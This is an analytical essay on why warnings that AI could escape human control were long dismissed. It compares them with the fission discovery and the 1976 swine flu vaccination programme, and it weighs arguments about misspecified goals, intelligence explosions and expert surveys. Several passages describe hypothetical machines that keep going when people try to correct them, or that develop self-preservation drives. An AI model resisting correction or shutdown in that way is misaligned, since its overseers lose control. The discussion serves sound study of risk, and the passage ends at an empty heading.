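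Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed this argument premise by premise in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. One premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that such talk caused the growth. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the concern about existential risk. More investment also need not reduce work on present problems, since some of it could fund that work.

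The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested in 2025 whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public from AI's immediate harms. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more than catastrophe did. This is good evidence that the public can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about parliaments, which have limited time for legislation. Even if the warnings do distract, that would be a reason to give them less time but would not affect whether they are true.

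Richards and colleagues also compared fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that the threat of infinite punishment makes it prudent to believe in God, however unlikely God may be. Bengio replied that 5 percent is not a tiny probability and that nobody needs to treat the loss as infinite. He is right on both points, but his 5 percent comes from the survey described above, and he admitted that such a figure can't settle policy alone. The underlying disagreement is about the probability, which the comparison with Pascal doesn't help settle.

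Swoboda and colleagues examine two further arguments. One attributes the danger to human failings rather than to machines. The other matters more for deciding when to act. Richards and colleagues point out that AI depends on people for electricity, chips, mines and repairs, so a machine that killed its suppliers would destroy itself. People would have to automate the whole economy before AI could do without them, and each major step would be a checkpoint at which they could stop. If so, there is no need to act on the distant danger until one of those steps comes into view.

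That is a more useful form of deferral than most, because it at least comes with things to watch for. But someone has to be willing to stop when the time comes. Conitzer uses game theory to analyse whether to start recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same choice. Invented numbers can show the difficulty. Suppose two companies would each lose 100 units in a disaster, and the risk of disaster is 10 percent if one starts and 12 percent if both do. A company that starts alone takes 8 units from its rival.

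If the rival holds back, starting brings 8 − 10 = −2, so it is better to hold back. If the rival starts, holding back brings −8 − 10 = −18 and joining brings −12, so it is better to join. Both companies would stop at the checkpoint if each could be sure the other would, which is roughly what the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* hoped better tools would make possible. But if the prize for starting alone is 12 units instead of 8, starting is better whatever the rival does, so assurances are no longer enough and somebody would have to enforce the stop.

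## Nuclear fission and the 1976 swine flu: a true warning and a false alarm

Nobody yet knows whether the gravest warnings about AI are true, but two older cases give some idea of how true and false warnings look before the outcome is known. In the 1930s the physicist Leo Szilard feared that someone would build atomic bombs, and the chemist Ida Noddack separately suggested nuclear fission, the reaction that would make them possible. Hardly anyone took up either idea. In 1976 American health officials warned that a deadly influenza might be returning, and two weeks after their advisers met, the president promised to vaccinate the whole country. The people who had to respond to these warnings did not yet know that the bomb was possible or that the pandemic would never come.

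### Atomic power in 1933

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was talking "moonshine". Russell later used this as a lesson for complacent AI researchers, but Rutherford was right about every method that anyone had tried. Physicists broke up atoms by firing positively charged particles at them. The nucleus is also positively charged and repels the particles, so nearly all of them missed. A hit could release more energy than the particle brought with it, but far more energy was wasted on the misses than the hits released.

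Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled from Germany to London, read about the speech in a newspaper and looked for a way around the obstacle it described. James Chadwick had identified the neutron the year before. It has no charge, so nuclei don't repel it. Szilard realised that if some element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the reaction would sustain itself and grow. After 80 doublings, a single neutron would have become about 10²⁴, nearly half the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium.

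Leo Szilard had read a novel by H. G. Wells in which atomic bombs destroy cities. He applied for a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and tried to get the British government to keep it secret. The War Office saw no need for secrecy, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in 1936.

Szilard's warning had a large gap because he knew of no element that could sustain a chain reaction. He first hoped beryllium would work, but his searches failed. Thirty years later, Good's argument for an intelligence explosion had the same kind of gap.

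### Noddack's suggestion

Enrico Fermi's group in Rome was meanwhile bombarding one element after another with neutrons. Many elements absorbed a neutron and turned into the next element in the periodic table. Uranium, number 92, was the heaviest element known, so Fermi hoped to make number 93. He found several new kinds of radioactivity, and showed that the one with a half-life of 13 minutes did not come from uranium or from most of the elements just below it. He thought it might come from element 93, but wrote that it was premature to settle on any explanation of the reactions.

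Noddack answered Fermi that autumn in a German chemistry journal. The article appears in full in Cordeiro, Ferreira and Soares (2025), *Fissão nuclear e transurânicos em nove traduções*. Fermi had separated his unknown substance by making it settle out of solution along with manganese dioxide. Noddack tried the same procedure on nearly all the stable elements and found that many of them settled out too, as did polonium, which Fermi had not checked. She concluded that he should have compared his substance with every known element, because when neutrons strike a heavy nucleus, she wrote, "it is conceivable that the nucleus breaks up into several large fragments".

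Noddack had sent a copy of her article to Rome, and Cordeiro and colleagues find that nearly all the leading groups knew of it. Fermi's group dealt with her point about polonium, but nobody tested the idea that the nucleus had broken up, and Noddack did not pursue it either.

Physicists had a strong reason to doubt her. In every nuclear reaction they had seen, the nucleus lost at most an alpha particle, a cluster of two protons and two neutrons. George Gamow's 1928 theory explained why. A fragment has to get through an energy barrier to escape, and its chance of doing so falls extremely fast as the fragment gets larger. *On the belated discovery of fission* (Pearson, 2015) estimates that, under this theory, a uranium nucleus struck by a slow neutron is 10⁴⁵³ times as likely to emit an alpha particle as to split in half. Noddack did not explain how a nucleus could split despite this barrier,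 so her suggestion was premature in Stent's sense.

She had not made the best case available, though. In a letter to the review Inference, the physicist Jeremy Bernstein points out that she did not discuss energy. Physicists already had good evidence that the particles in medium-sized nuclei are more tightly bound than those in uranium, so splitting uranium should release a great deal of energy. This argument would have given physicists a reason to look, although it would not have shown how the nucleus could split. A boulder in a hollow near the top of a hill also has plenty of energy to release, but it stays where it is. Pearson thinks Fermi might have taken more notice if he had considered the energy argument.

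Other reasons had less to do with the claim itself. Noddack was a chemist writing for chemists, in a journal that most physicists did not read, and Szilard never heard of her article. She and her husband Walter had discovered the element rhenium, but in the 1920s they had also claimed to have discovered element 43, which they named masurium. According to the German Chemical Society (GDCh), other scientists strongly disputed the masurium claim because the couple could not confirm it. Emilio Segrè, a member of Fermi's group, later suggested that this had made people suspicious of her. Many colleagues also found her disagreeable and thought she was a Nazi.

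The masurium affair was a fair reason to check Noddack's experiments carefully, but her suggestion about uranium did not depend on her own measurements. It pointed out a gap in Fermi's proof. Colleagues also took the Noddacks seriously enough to nominate them for the Nobel Prize four times between 1932 and 1937.

### Four years of puzzles

By 1937 Lise Meitner, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had identified at least nine kinds of radioactive decay in their uranium experiments. They could explain them only by assuming that some nuclei existed in several long-lived forms, which was very unusual. In Paris in 1938, Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavel Savić found a substance that behaved like lanthanum, element 57. They took it for an element close to uranium, because a jump of 35 places in the periodic table seemed impossible.

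Some researchers missed or discarded even stranger results. Strassmann reported signs of barium, element 56, in 1936, and Meitner told him to discard the results. Fermi's group tested whether neutrons made uranium emit alpha particles, using an ionisation chamber, which detects charged particles by the electrical pulses they cause. They covered the uranium with foil to block the weaker alpha particles it emits anyway, and saw nothing remarkable. Other groups apparently saw unusually large pulses and blamed the electronics.

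In December 1938 Hahn and Strassmann proved that a substance they had taken for radium was barium. They wrote that as chemists they had to accept this, but as nuclear chemists working close to physics they could not yet bring themselves to, and that a series of strange coincidences might have misled them. They submitted the paper on 22 December, twelve days after Fermi received a Nobel Prize partly for the new elements he was thought to have made.

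Meitner, who was of Jewish origin, had fled to Sweden that year. Hahn wrote to her about the barium, and she discussed it with her nephew Otto Frisch over Christmas. They pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid, held together by something like surface tension and pushed apart by the electrical repulsion between its protons. They estimated that the two forces cancel out at roughly 100 protons. Uranium has 92, so one extra neutron may make the drop wobble until it splits. Each split should release about 200 million electron volts, roughly 15 million times the energy that binds the electron in a hydrogen atom.

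In early January 1939 Frisch told Niels Bohr, who exclaimed, "Oh, what idiots we have all been!" Frisch then looked for the fragments with an ionisation chamber. *Physical Evidence for the Division of Heavy Nuclei under Neutron Bombardment* reports about 15 large pulses a minute with a neutron source next to the uranium, and none in several hours when either was removed. Frisch submitted this paper, and he and Meitner submitted their explanation, on 16 January, 25 days after Hahn and Strassmann had sent off their hesitant paper.

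Physicists changed their minds quickly because within a month they had a chemical proof, a mechanism and a test that others could repeat. Gamow's barrier still existed, but he had assumed that a neutron knocks a ready-made fragment out of the nucleus, whereas Meitner and Frisch proposed that the whole nucleus changes shape.

Szilard saw at once that uranium might be the element he had been looking for. He still had to find out whether it gave off enough neutrons when it split, and he wanted physicists to keep their results secret in the meantime. By Szilard's later account, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility. Isidor Rabi, a colleague at Columbia University, asked what that meant, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote if you may die of it. Experiments in New York and Paris soon found the neutrons, and Fermi had a reactor running in December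 1942.

### Whether the physicists were wrong to wait

Hook's defence of the initial scepticism towards Noddack seems right, at least about whether physicists should have believed her suggestion. Accepting it in 1934 would have meant setting aside a successful theory on the basis of one sentence in a chemistry journal.

It is much less convincing about whether the idea was worth testing. Pearson notes that Frisch's experiment would have been no harder in 1935, and Frisch did it in under two weeks. Polanyi defended neglect on the grounds that there were too many strange claims to test, but Fermi had only a short list of explanations for his own results, and he needed to rule out the others before claiming a new element.

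Hook's defenders can reply that the test looks obvious only in hindsight, and that several excellent laboratories did not think of it. They can also question whether discovering fission earlier would have been good. Bernstein and Pearson think it might have started a nuclear arms race years before the war, perhaps to Germany's advantage. If the delay prevented this, it did so by luck, since the physicists who ignored Noddack were not trying to delay a weapon.

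### The outbreak at Fort Dix

In January 1976 a respiratory disease spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey. Most of the influenza was of the usual strain, but by 13 February laboratories had identified swine flu in five soldiers, one of whom had died (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006, *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976*). None of the patients interviewed had recently been near a pig.

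Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, reconstructed what officials made of this. Joseph Califano, the next administration's health secretary, had asked the two Harvard professors, one of government and one of public health, to draw lessons from the affair. They found that experts had several reasons for alarm:

- the virus had evidently passed from person to person;
- its surface proteins differed from those of the flu then circulating, and leading experts assumed that a pandemic follows whenever that happens;
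- hardly anyone under 50 would have antibodies against it;
- experts believed that a related virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed some 20 million people, about 500,000 of them in the United States.

The timing also seemed right for a pandemic. In *The New York Times* that February, the virologist Edwin Kilbourne pointed out that pandemics had come 11 years apart, in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and urged officials to prepare for the next. But the pattern was based on only three dates, and it put the next pandemic in 1979, not 1976.

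By early March there was also evidence against the warning. Officials knew of 13 soldiers who had fallen ill, one of whom had died, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. (Gaydos and colleagues give a later estimate of about 230.) Nobody had found the virus spreading between people anywhere else in the world, and even at Fort Dix the ordinary strain seemed to have displaced it. But the flu season was ending, so a new virus might spread unnoticed until the autumn, and no laboratory test could show how deadly it would be.

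### From a small chance to a promise

On 10 March the outside experts who advised the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) on vaccines met in Atlanta. Kilbourne, who attended, thought a pandemic very likely. Neustadt and Fineberg report that most of the others privately put the chance between 2 and 20 percent but did not discuss these figures with one another. They agreed that manufacturers should make a vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it.

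Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington, repeatedly asked about stockpiling the vaccine. He wanted to know what evidence, about the disease or the group's own preparations, would persuade them to stockpile it rather than go on preparing to vaccinate everyone. Nobody answered him, and David Sencer, who ran the CDC and chaired the meeting, did not encourage the discussion. Sencer's staff had already dismissed stockpiling because a vaccine takes two weeks to work and air travellers could spread the flu across the country in less time.

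Sencer then wrote a memorandum for his superiors. He called a pandemic a "strong possibility" and described the choice as "go or no go", with two weeks to decide. The deadline came from the manufacturers, who grew vaccine in hens' eggs and needed to order them. Two days after Sencer finished the memorandum, David Mathews, the health secretary, wrote to the budget director that the 1918 virus would return and kill a million Americans that year.

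The advisers' private odds were for the virus spreading. Most of them doubted that it would also be as deadly as in 1918. If spread and 1918-level deadliness each had a 2 percent chance, the chance of both was 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. At 20 percent each, it was 1 in 25. Within five days, a possibility about that unlikely was being stated as a prediction.

Sencer and Donald Millar, who directed the vaccination programme at the CDC, later disputed part of this history in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They maintain that the CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic and that someone on Mathews's staff brought it up. But the second of the "facts" in Sencer's memorandum was that the new virus was related to the one implicated in 1918, and the memorandum then gave the number of Americans who had died.

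President Gerald Ford wanted to hear from scientists outside the government before he decided. On 24 March he asked a room full of them who favoured going ahead, and all raised their hands. He asked for objections, heard none, and offered to see anyone with doubts in private. One expert later regretted keeping quiet. Alexander had not been invited. Ford then appeared with Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the two polio vaccines, and asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman, and child in the United States". That evening CBS News reported that some doctors privately thought the programme "premature and unwise".

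### The programme and its end

Trials showed that children would need two doses. The manufacturers refused to release the vaccine unless the government protected them against lawsuits, and Congress did not pass the necessary law until August. Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 died soon after being vaccinated at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended their programmes. Investigators found no link to the vaccine. Millar explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die on any given day, so a million vaccinations in that age group would be followed within a day by at least 100 deaths unrelated to the vaccine. It might have been better for him to explain this before vaccination began.

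In November doctors in Minnesota and elsewhere began reporting patients who had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis, after vaccination. A survey of neurologists in 11 states suggested that the vaccine had increased the risk. By then only one person in the country (in Missouri) had caught swine flu without an obvious link to pigs. The government suspended the programme on 16 December and never resumed mass vaccination.

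The programme had vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a review of the history of vaccine scares, puts the increase in Guillain-Barré syndrome at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 cases. Sencer and Millar are right that the vaccinations would have been well worth this harm if the pandemic had come. Califano dismissed Sencer in February 1977.

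### Two decisions treated as one

Neustadt and Fineberg blamed, among other things, overconfidence in theories that rested on little evidence and the personal agendas of people who wanted to prove the value of preventive medicine. Their most important criticism was that Sencer had combined the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to give it to people. Manufacturers had to order eggs within two weeks to have a vaccine by the autumn, but the decision to inject it didn't have to be made in March.

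Buying the vaccine was easy to defend. Even if the chance of a pandemic that killed a million people was only 1 in 2,500, that meant 400 expected deaths, and the $135 million cost comes to about $340,000 per expected death. Milder pandemics were more likely, which strengthens the case. Injecting the vaccine was harder to defend, because it exposed tens of millions of healthy people to any side effects, and the case for doing so weakened as months passed without an outbreak.

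Suppose an adviser began with a 20 percent chance of a pandemic, and thought that a virus which was going to cause one had a one in four chance of staying hidden until December. By December the chance would have fallen to

(0.20 × 0.25) / (0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80) ≈ 6 percent.

An adviser who started at 2 percent would have lowered that estimate to about half a percent. The one-in-four figure is invented, but any adviser who had written down such a figure in March would have had a reason to reconsider in the autumn.

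Officials told Ford that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown, and both statements remained true no matter how long passed without another outbreak. Sencer pointed out that officials did review the programme in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg thought perhaps only the December review counted, because officials had never stated the assumptions they would need to check. They suggested that Sencer could have made vaccination depend on a trigger everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a certain size.

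The strongest objection is still that flu spreads fast. Leading sceptics in the states said they could have vaccinated people within two months of a new outbreak, but nobody tested this, and two months might have been too long. Thirty years later, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Kilbourne still defended immediate vaccination as the best reading of the science in an unprecedented situation. Sencer and Millar also thought it better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, though they conceded that the decision to start vaccinating on the evidence from Fort Dix deserves serious debate.

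Officials had their own reason not to wait, because they expected more blame for missing a pandemic than for raising a false alarm. One of Sencer's colleagues warned him how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. Fermi, by contrast, stood to lose a discovery if Noddack was right.

### Telling the cases apart

| | Fission, late 1934 | Swine flu, March 1976 |
|---|---|---|
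| Who raised it | A refugee physicist, and a chemist with a disputed discovery | The government's disease experts and nearly all their advisers |
| Mechanism | Clear for a chain reaction, none for splitting a nucleus | Well understood: a new virus and few people with antibodies |
| Analogy | Known reactions, in which nuclei lose only small pieces | The pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 |
| Cost of taking it seriously | A few weeks' work in one laboratory | $135 million, and injections for over 200 million people |
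| Quick test | Possible, but nobody thought of it | None for how far the virus would spread or how deadly it would be |

Someone who judged the two warnings by credentials and mechanism would have been wrong both times. Analogy with past cases was no more reliable. Physicists had seen hundreds of nuclear reactions and flu experts only a few pandemics, so the physicists had much better grounds for their confidence, yet they missed something real.

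It would have been more useful to consider how much a response would cost and whether the claim could be tested, although neither shows whether a claim is true. Noddack's suggestion was easy to check, so it was worth checking even if it was probably wrong. Nobody could check the flu warning quickly, but officials could have split the response into a cheap step that had to come early and a riskier one that could wait for evidence. Michie's group of AI researchers had settled on doing nothing in 1972, while the health officials had settled on doing everything, and neither group set conditions for changing course.

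The label "false alarm" can also mislead. If the chance of a pandemic really was between 2 and 20 percent, there would be no pandemic at least four times out of five. So the fact that none came doesn't show that the experts were wrong to prepare for one.

Two cases can't show how often neglected claims turn out to be true, especially as people remember these two for how they ended. Noddack's own article describes a false claim that people forget. The engineer Odolen Koblic announced that he had found element 93 in water used to wash uranium ore, and named it bohemium. Newspapers around the world repeated the story. Koblic withdrew the claim after Noddack analysed his samples and found mostly tungsten and vanadium compounds. Anyone who concludes from fission that scientists should believe neglected chemists also has to consider false claims like Koblic's.

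The question of whether uranium could split was also unusually easy to settle by experiment. Frisch could safely split a few atoms at a time on a laboratory bench, and a few atoms split in the same way as a kilogram. In 1976 no one could run a small-scale experiment to find out whether swine flu would cause a pandemic. Researchers test AI systems, but the gravest warnings concern systems more capable than any they have tested, which might behave well until people could no longer stop them.

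## Which features made the AI warnings seem implausible

In four episodes between 1960 and 2016, people warned that machines might escape human control. Most of the computer scientists who responded thought the danger was unreal or could wait, whereas health officials acted on the swine flu warning within weeks. The four episodes differ in several ways, so comparing them can help test some explanations for the scientists' reaction.

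| Episode | Standing of the warners | State of the machines | Link to accepted theory | Action proposed | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Wiener, a famous mathematician from outside AI | A checkers program that beat its programmer; amateur chess | Close for badly stated goals, none for machines that dominate people | Foresight, nothing specific | Refutation |
| 1972 | Good, an eminent codebreaker; Michie and other leading AI researchers | A robot that assembled a water pump; chess far below master level | Close for the reward button, none for the intelligence explosion | Audits and more research, but the signed statement called for nothing | Deferral, then neglect |
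| 2000 to 2012 | Joy, a leading computer scientist from outside AI; Yudkowsky, self-taught | Robots with little common sense; progress that researchers called disappointing | Close for goals, none for the speed of self-improvement | Joy: give up some research. Yudkowsky: work out safe goals first | Refutation and neglect, some deferral |
| 2014 to 2016 | Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher; Russell, co-author of the standard textbook | Good image labelling, mediocre translation | Close for an agent that plans, none for the speed of self-improvement | A research programme, with grants | Mostly deferral |

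### What the comparison rules out

The people who gave these warnings ranged from a world-famous mathematician to a man without a degree, and they received nearly the same verdict. The group at Villa Serbelloni included the researcher who had named AI, so outsider status can't fully explain the dismissals. It may have affected whether anyone replied. *Science* printed Samuel's rebuttal of Wiener within months, while few academics engaged with the Singularity Institute. But academics also largely ignored the article by Good, who was not an amateur.

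AI researchers seem to have discounted outsiders in general, whether those outsiders expected more of AI than they did or less. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thought the researchers too optimistic, attacked their methods in a RAND Corporation report called "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". Muehlhauser (2016) reread the old forecasts and the criticism of them, and found Dreyfus largely right. He also found that AI researchers hardly answered Dreyfus and often misrepresented him when they did.

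Comparing the four episodes can show that a cause was unnecessary, or that it came too late to explain a particular reply, but it can't show how much each cause contributed. There are at least seven plausible causes for only four episodes, several of the causes changed at the same time, and no episode ended with the field accepting the warning.

### Stent's criterion, claim by claim

A claim is premature by Stent's criterion if it has no simple logical link to accepted knowledge. The warnings contained several claims, only some of which meet this criterion.

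Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, argued at a panel discussion in 1961 that a computer can imitate any other machine, so if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory can imitate a brain. He added that the imitation might run very slowly, and that somebody would first have to describe the brain in exact detail, which nobody could do. The possibility of human-level machines therefore followed from accepted theory in a step or two, but nobody had the means to build them. The librarian Mortimer Taube rejected even the possibility in a book published the same year, because he thought that a theorem by Kurt Gödel about the limits of formal systems ruled out machine intelligence. Muehlhauser objects that Taube never explained why the theorem would rule out intelligence in machines but not in brains.

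The argument from misspecified goals was even closer to what people knew. Samuel's own checkers program added up weighted features to get a score. If a programmer leaves a feature out of such a score, its weight is in effect zero, and the program will give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in score. Suppose a program plans delivery routes by a score that counts parcels but not injuries. If one plan delivers 100 parcels and hurts nobody, and another delivers 101 and hurts five people, the program picks the second. Anyone who had programmed a computer to find a maximum could follow this reasoning, so the claim was not premature.

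A critic can reply that the argument covers only half of what the warners needed to show. Programmers find and correct such mistakes all the time. A catastrophe also requires a machine that keeps going when people try to correct it, and nobody in 1960 had a theory of such machines. McCarthy and later Omohundro supplied the missing steps, but only for a machine that plans ahead and knows that people might interfere, and no such machine existed. The reply seems right for 1960 but was weaker by 2014. By then, AI textbooks had long defined an intelligent agent in a way that made the missing steps easy to supply, although nobody yet knew how to build a very capable one.

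Good's idea of an intelligence explosion was premature because, although its steps follow from one another, there was no accepted theory of intelligence to link them to. Nobody could say how to measure intelligence, or how much of it a designer needs to produce a better designer. Some researchers doubt that such a theory will ever exist. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote the view that intelligence is a messy conglomerate of rules of thumb, each specific to its task. They answer that a machine that had mastered all of our rules of thumb would still be dangerous. That may be so, but it doesn't support Good's argument, because such a machine might have to improve its skills one at a time.

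Good's idea of an intelligence explosion was only one step from accepted knowledge. Engineers in 1965 understood runaway feedback very well, and Wiener had built cybernetics around feedback. But the same theory also allows the process to die out, and nobody could measure which way it would go for machines that design machines, so the theory could show only that an explosion might happen.

### Reasons that were good at the time

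Critics in every episode pointed out that the machines were weak. In 1963 Shannon considered what people would do if machines became smarter than them and began to take over. Judging by the machines he knew, he thought the problem was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. Even people who worked on preventing the danger agreed with the critics about existing machines. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) proposed 29 lines of research to help prevent human extinction, but wrote that the AI systems then in use posed no such risk.

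The weakness of early machines was probably the most important reason the warnings seemed implausible. After 2022 the machines improved sharply while the arguments stayed much the same, and Hinton and Bengio changed their minds. This is unusually good historical evidence that the machines' abilities had shaped their views. LeCun saw the same improvement and was not persuaded, so weak machines don't explain every sceptic's position. They gave researchers a good reason to think the danger wasn't close but much less reason to think it would never come, so Shannon's "if" expressed more doubt than his evidence supported.

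Researchers also remembered their field's poor record of predicting its own progress. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. By the mid-1970s researchers had become more careful. Muehlhauser cites a collection of published forecasts of human-level AI, only three of which date from between 1971 and 1992. The AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that his field had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". In 1984 he moderated a panel where senior researchers warned their colleagues against overselling, and he introduced the phrase "AI winter" for the disaster they feared.

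AI researchers had seen funders lose patience before. The US government cancelled its spending on machine translation after a critical report in 1966, and money for neural networks nearly disappeared after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 how little the simplest ones could do. Embarrassment, or fear of another collapse, seems a better explanation than lack of money for why researchers stopped discussing human-level AI. They hardly discussed it even while the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, mostly by selling programs for narrow expert tasks.

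The field's record of predictions can't explain Samuel's reply in 1960, when Simon's prediction still had seven years to run. In the later episodes it was a fair reason to distrust anybody's dates, including Yudkowsky's, but it didn't count against Bostrom's argument, which didn't depend on a date. The record was also a little better than its reputation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, and writers have repeated the remark ever since. Minsky denied making it, and the article contained at least one clear error, giving Turing's first name as "Ronald".

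A sceptic could also complain, as Etzioni did in 2016, that the warners had no data. Hook notes that scientists sometimes have to accept a causal claim without the ideal experiment. Nobody can ethically assign people at random to smoke, and the statistician R. A. Fisher, a heavy smoker, used that gap to suggest that a gene caused both the habit and lung cancer. But doctors had a great many patients to compare, and the warners had no comparable cases. They had a chain of reasoning, and chains are fragile. Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, objected that every doomsday scenario needs a long sequence of ifs and fails if any one of them does. If a reader gives each of five steps an 80 percent chance, and the steps are independent, the whole chain has a chance of

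0.8⁵ ≈ 33 percent.

The warning rested on an argument with several steps, so it was reasonable to be less sure of the conclusion than of any single step. That didn't justify ignoring the conclusion, since a one in three chance of catastrophe would be appalling, and there may be other routes to the same disaster. To dismiss the warning this way, a critic had to show that some of the steps were very unlikely.

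Many researchers saw nothing useful they could do. The computer scientist Michael Littman, whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, was happy for people to raise awareness, but compared proposing specific safeguards to trying to "engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". The comparison fits 1960 and 1972 well, when detailed safeguards would have been designed for the wrong machines. But it also shows the danger of waiting. Cars were on the roads for decades before they had airbags, and many people died in the meantime, though a society can survive learning that way when each accident kills only a few people.

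Critch and Krueger suggested four historical factors that might explain why so little technical writing on extinction risk existed in 2020. The first, a related difficulty, is that human survival involves so many people, present and future, that it is a hard goal for any single researcher to pursue. They did not test these factors, but a 2016 survey they cite is consistent with the first. Forty-eight percent of the machine-learning researchers surveyed wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, and only 12 percent wanted less. Yet most of those asked about misspecified goals thought other problems in AI were more valuable to work on, so apparently many of the researchers wanted others to do this research.

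Researchers did take up such work once Russell described some of it and Musk's donation paid for it, though it's hard to say whether the ideas or the money attracted them more. Another of Critch and Krueger's factors suggests that the work seemed neglected partly because of how researchers described it. Most work that might help prevent extinction also helps with smaller problems, so researchers justify it by the smaller ones. Someone who made a household robot switch off reliably could be helping to prevent extinction without mentioning it.

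### Reasons that were bad

The warnings sounded like stories, partly because the people giving them used stories to explain them. Wiener illustrated misspecified goals with "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after his son dies in the machinery at work. He also mentioned the genie of the *Arabian Nights*. The tales make his point very well, but they also made it easy for Samuel to reply that a machine is not a genie, although Wiener had never claimed that it was.

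Popular culture strengthened the association. Hong quotes a comic 1961 poem in which scientists fear that thinking machines will "make mincemeat of Wieners". Burck opened his 1964 article with Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science-fiction magazines. By 1970 cinemas had shown *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Colossus*, both about intelligent computers that escape control. The 2009 AAAI panel still contrasted its own view with those of "futurists and science-fiction authors". Critch and Krueger think that sensational press reports deterred some academics from the subject.

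Critics' own words make it fairly clear that the association with science fiction films mattered. It wasn't decisive, since only a few years after those films, about half of the researchers who answered Michie's question about a machine takeover saw more than a negligible risk. It was also a bad reason to dismiss the warnings, because novelists had written about atomic bombs and journeys to the Moon before either was real. At most, someone who knew an idea only from films had no reason to think anyone had checked it.

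A less obvious mistake was to set aside stronger claims along with the weakest one. Samuel rejected the idea of a machine with a will of its own but did not address the war game. The men at Villa Serbelloni postponed concern about the dangers of city computer networks along with those of superhuman machines. In the 2000s, researchers heard about misspecified goals largely from people who also expected an intelligence explosion. They had good reason to doubt the explosion, but a machine with a misspecified goal can do harm even if it never designs another machine. The warners share the blame because they usually presented the claims together.

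Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which predates his survey of the same title with Ambartsoumean, lists some 35 objections in six groups. Only a handful concern timing. Thirteen are technical, such as the claims that people can always turn the machine off or that a program without a body can't hurt anyone. Advances in AI would have been enough to refute most objections about timing, but they don't by themselves refute the claim that an off switch will always work.

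Yampolskiy blames bias for two of the objections, that safety researchers don't write code and that most AI researchers aren't worried. He is right about the first, because whether someone writes code has no bearing on whether their argument is sound. But the majority's opinion is evidence for anyone who can't judge the argument, even if it doesn't help a researcher who can. Yampolskiy, himself an advocate, likens some critics to climate change deniers and accuses them of rejecting the consensus of the AI safety community. Many people join that community because they are already worried, so their agreement carries less weight than agreement among climate scientists.

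### Whether the critics knew the arguments

Yampolskiy also thinks that many sceptics have never read the literature, or know only weak versions of the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to measure this by emailing a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers. The 111 who replied rated how well they knew certain terms and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Only 21 percent knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Forty-two percent agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about.

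People who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The gap was larger for "scalable oversight", which means supervising machines more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew that term, 15 percent agreed that people can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

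Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement. But worry could just as easily lead people to read about AI risk and learn its vocabulary. The sample also included up to ten or so AI safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that had funded the study. Because they knew the terms and were worried, they could account for much of the weak correlation between familiarity and concern in such a small survey. Respondents may also have known an idea without knowing the term for it. Fifty-one percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what "instrumental convergence" means.

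The study included an experiment that could have given better evidence. Each respondent read one of four short passages: Russell on misspecified goals, Joy's essay of 2000, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention advanced AI. If critics were sceptical mainly because they hadn't encountered the argument, Russell's passage should have made them more concerned. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people remained by then, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. A few minutes of reading also may not change a view held for years. Some critics were unfamiliar with the argument, but nobody has shown that this caused much of the doubt.

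### Pressures that were not reasons

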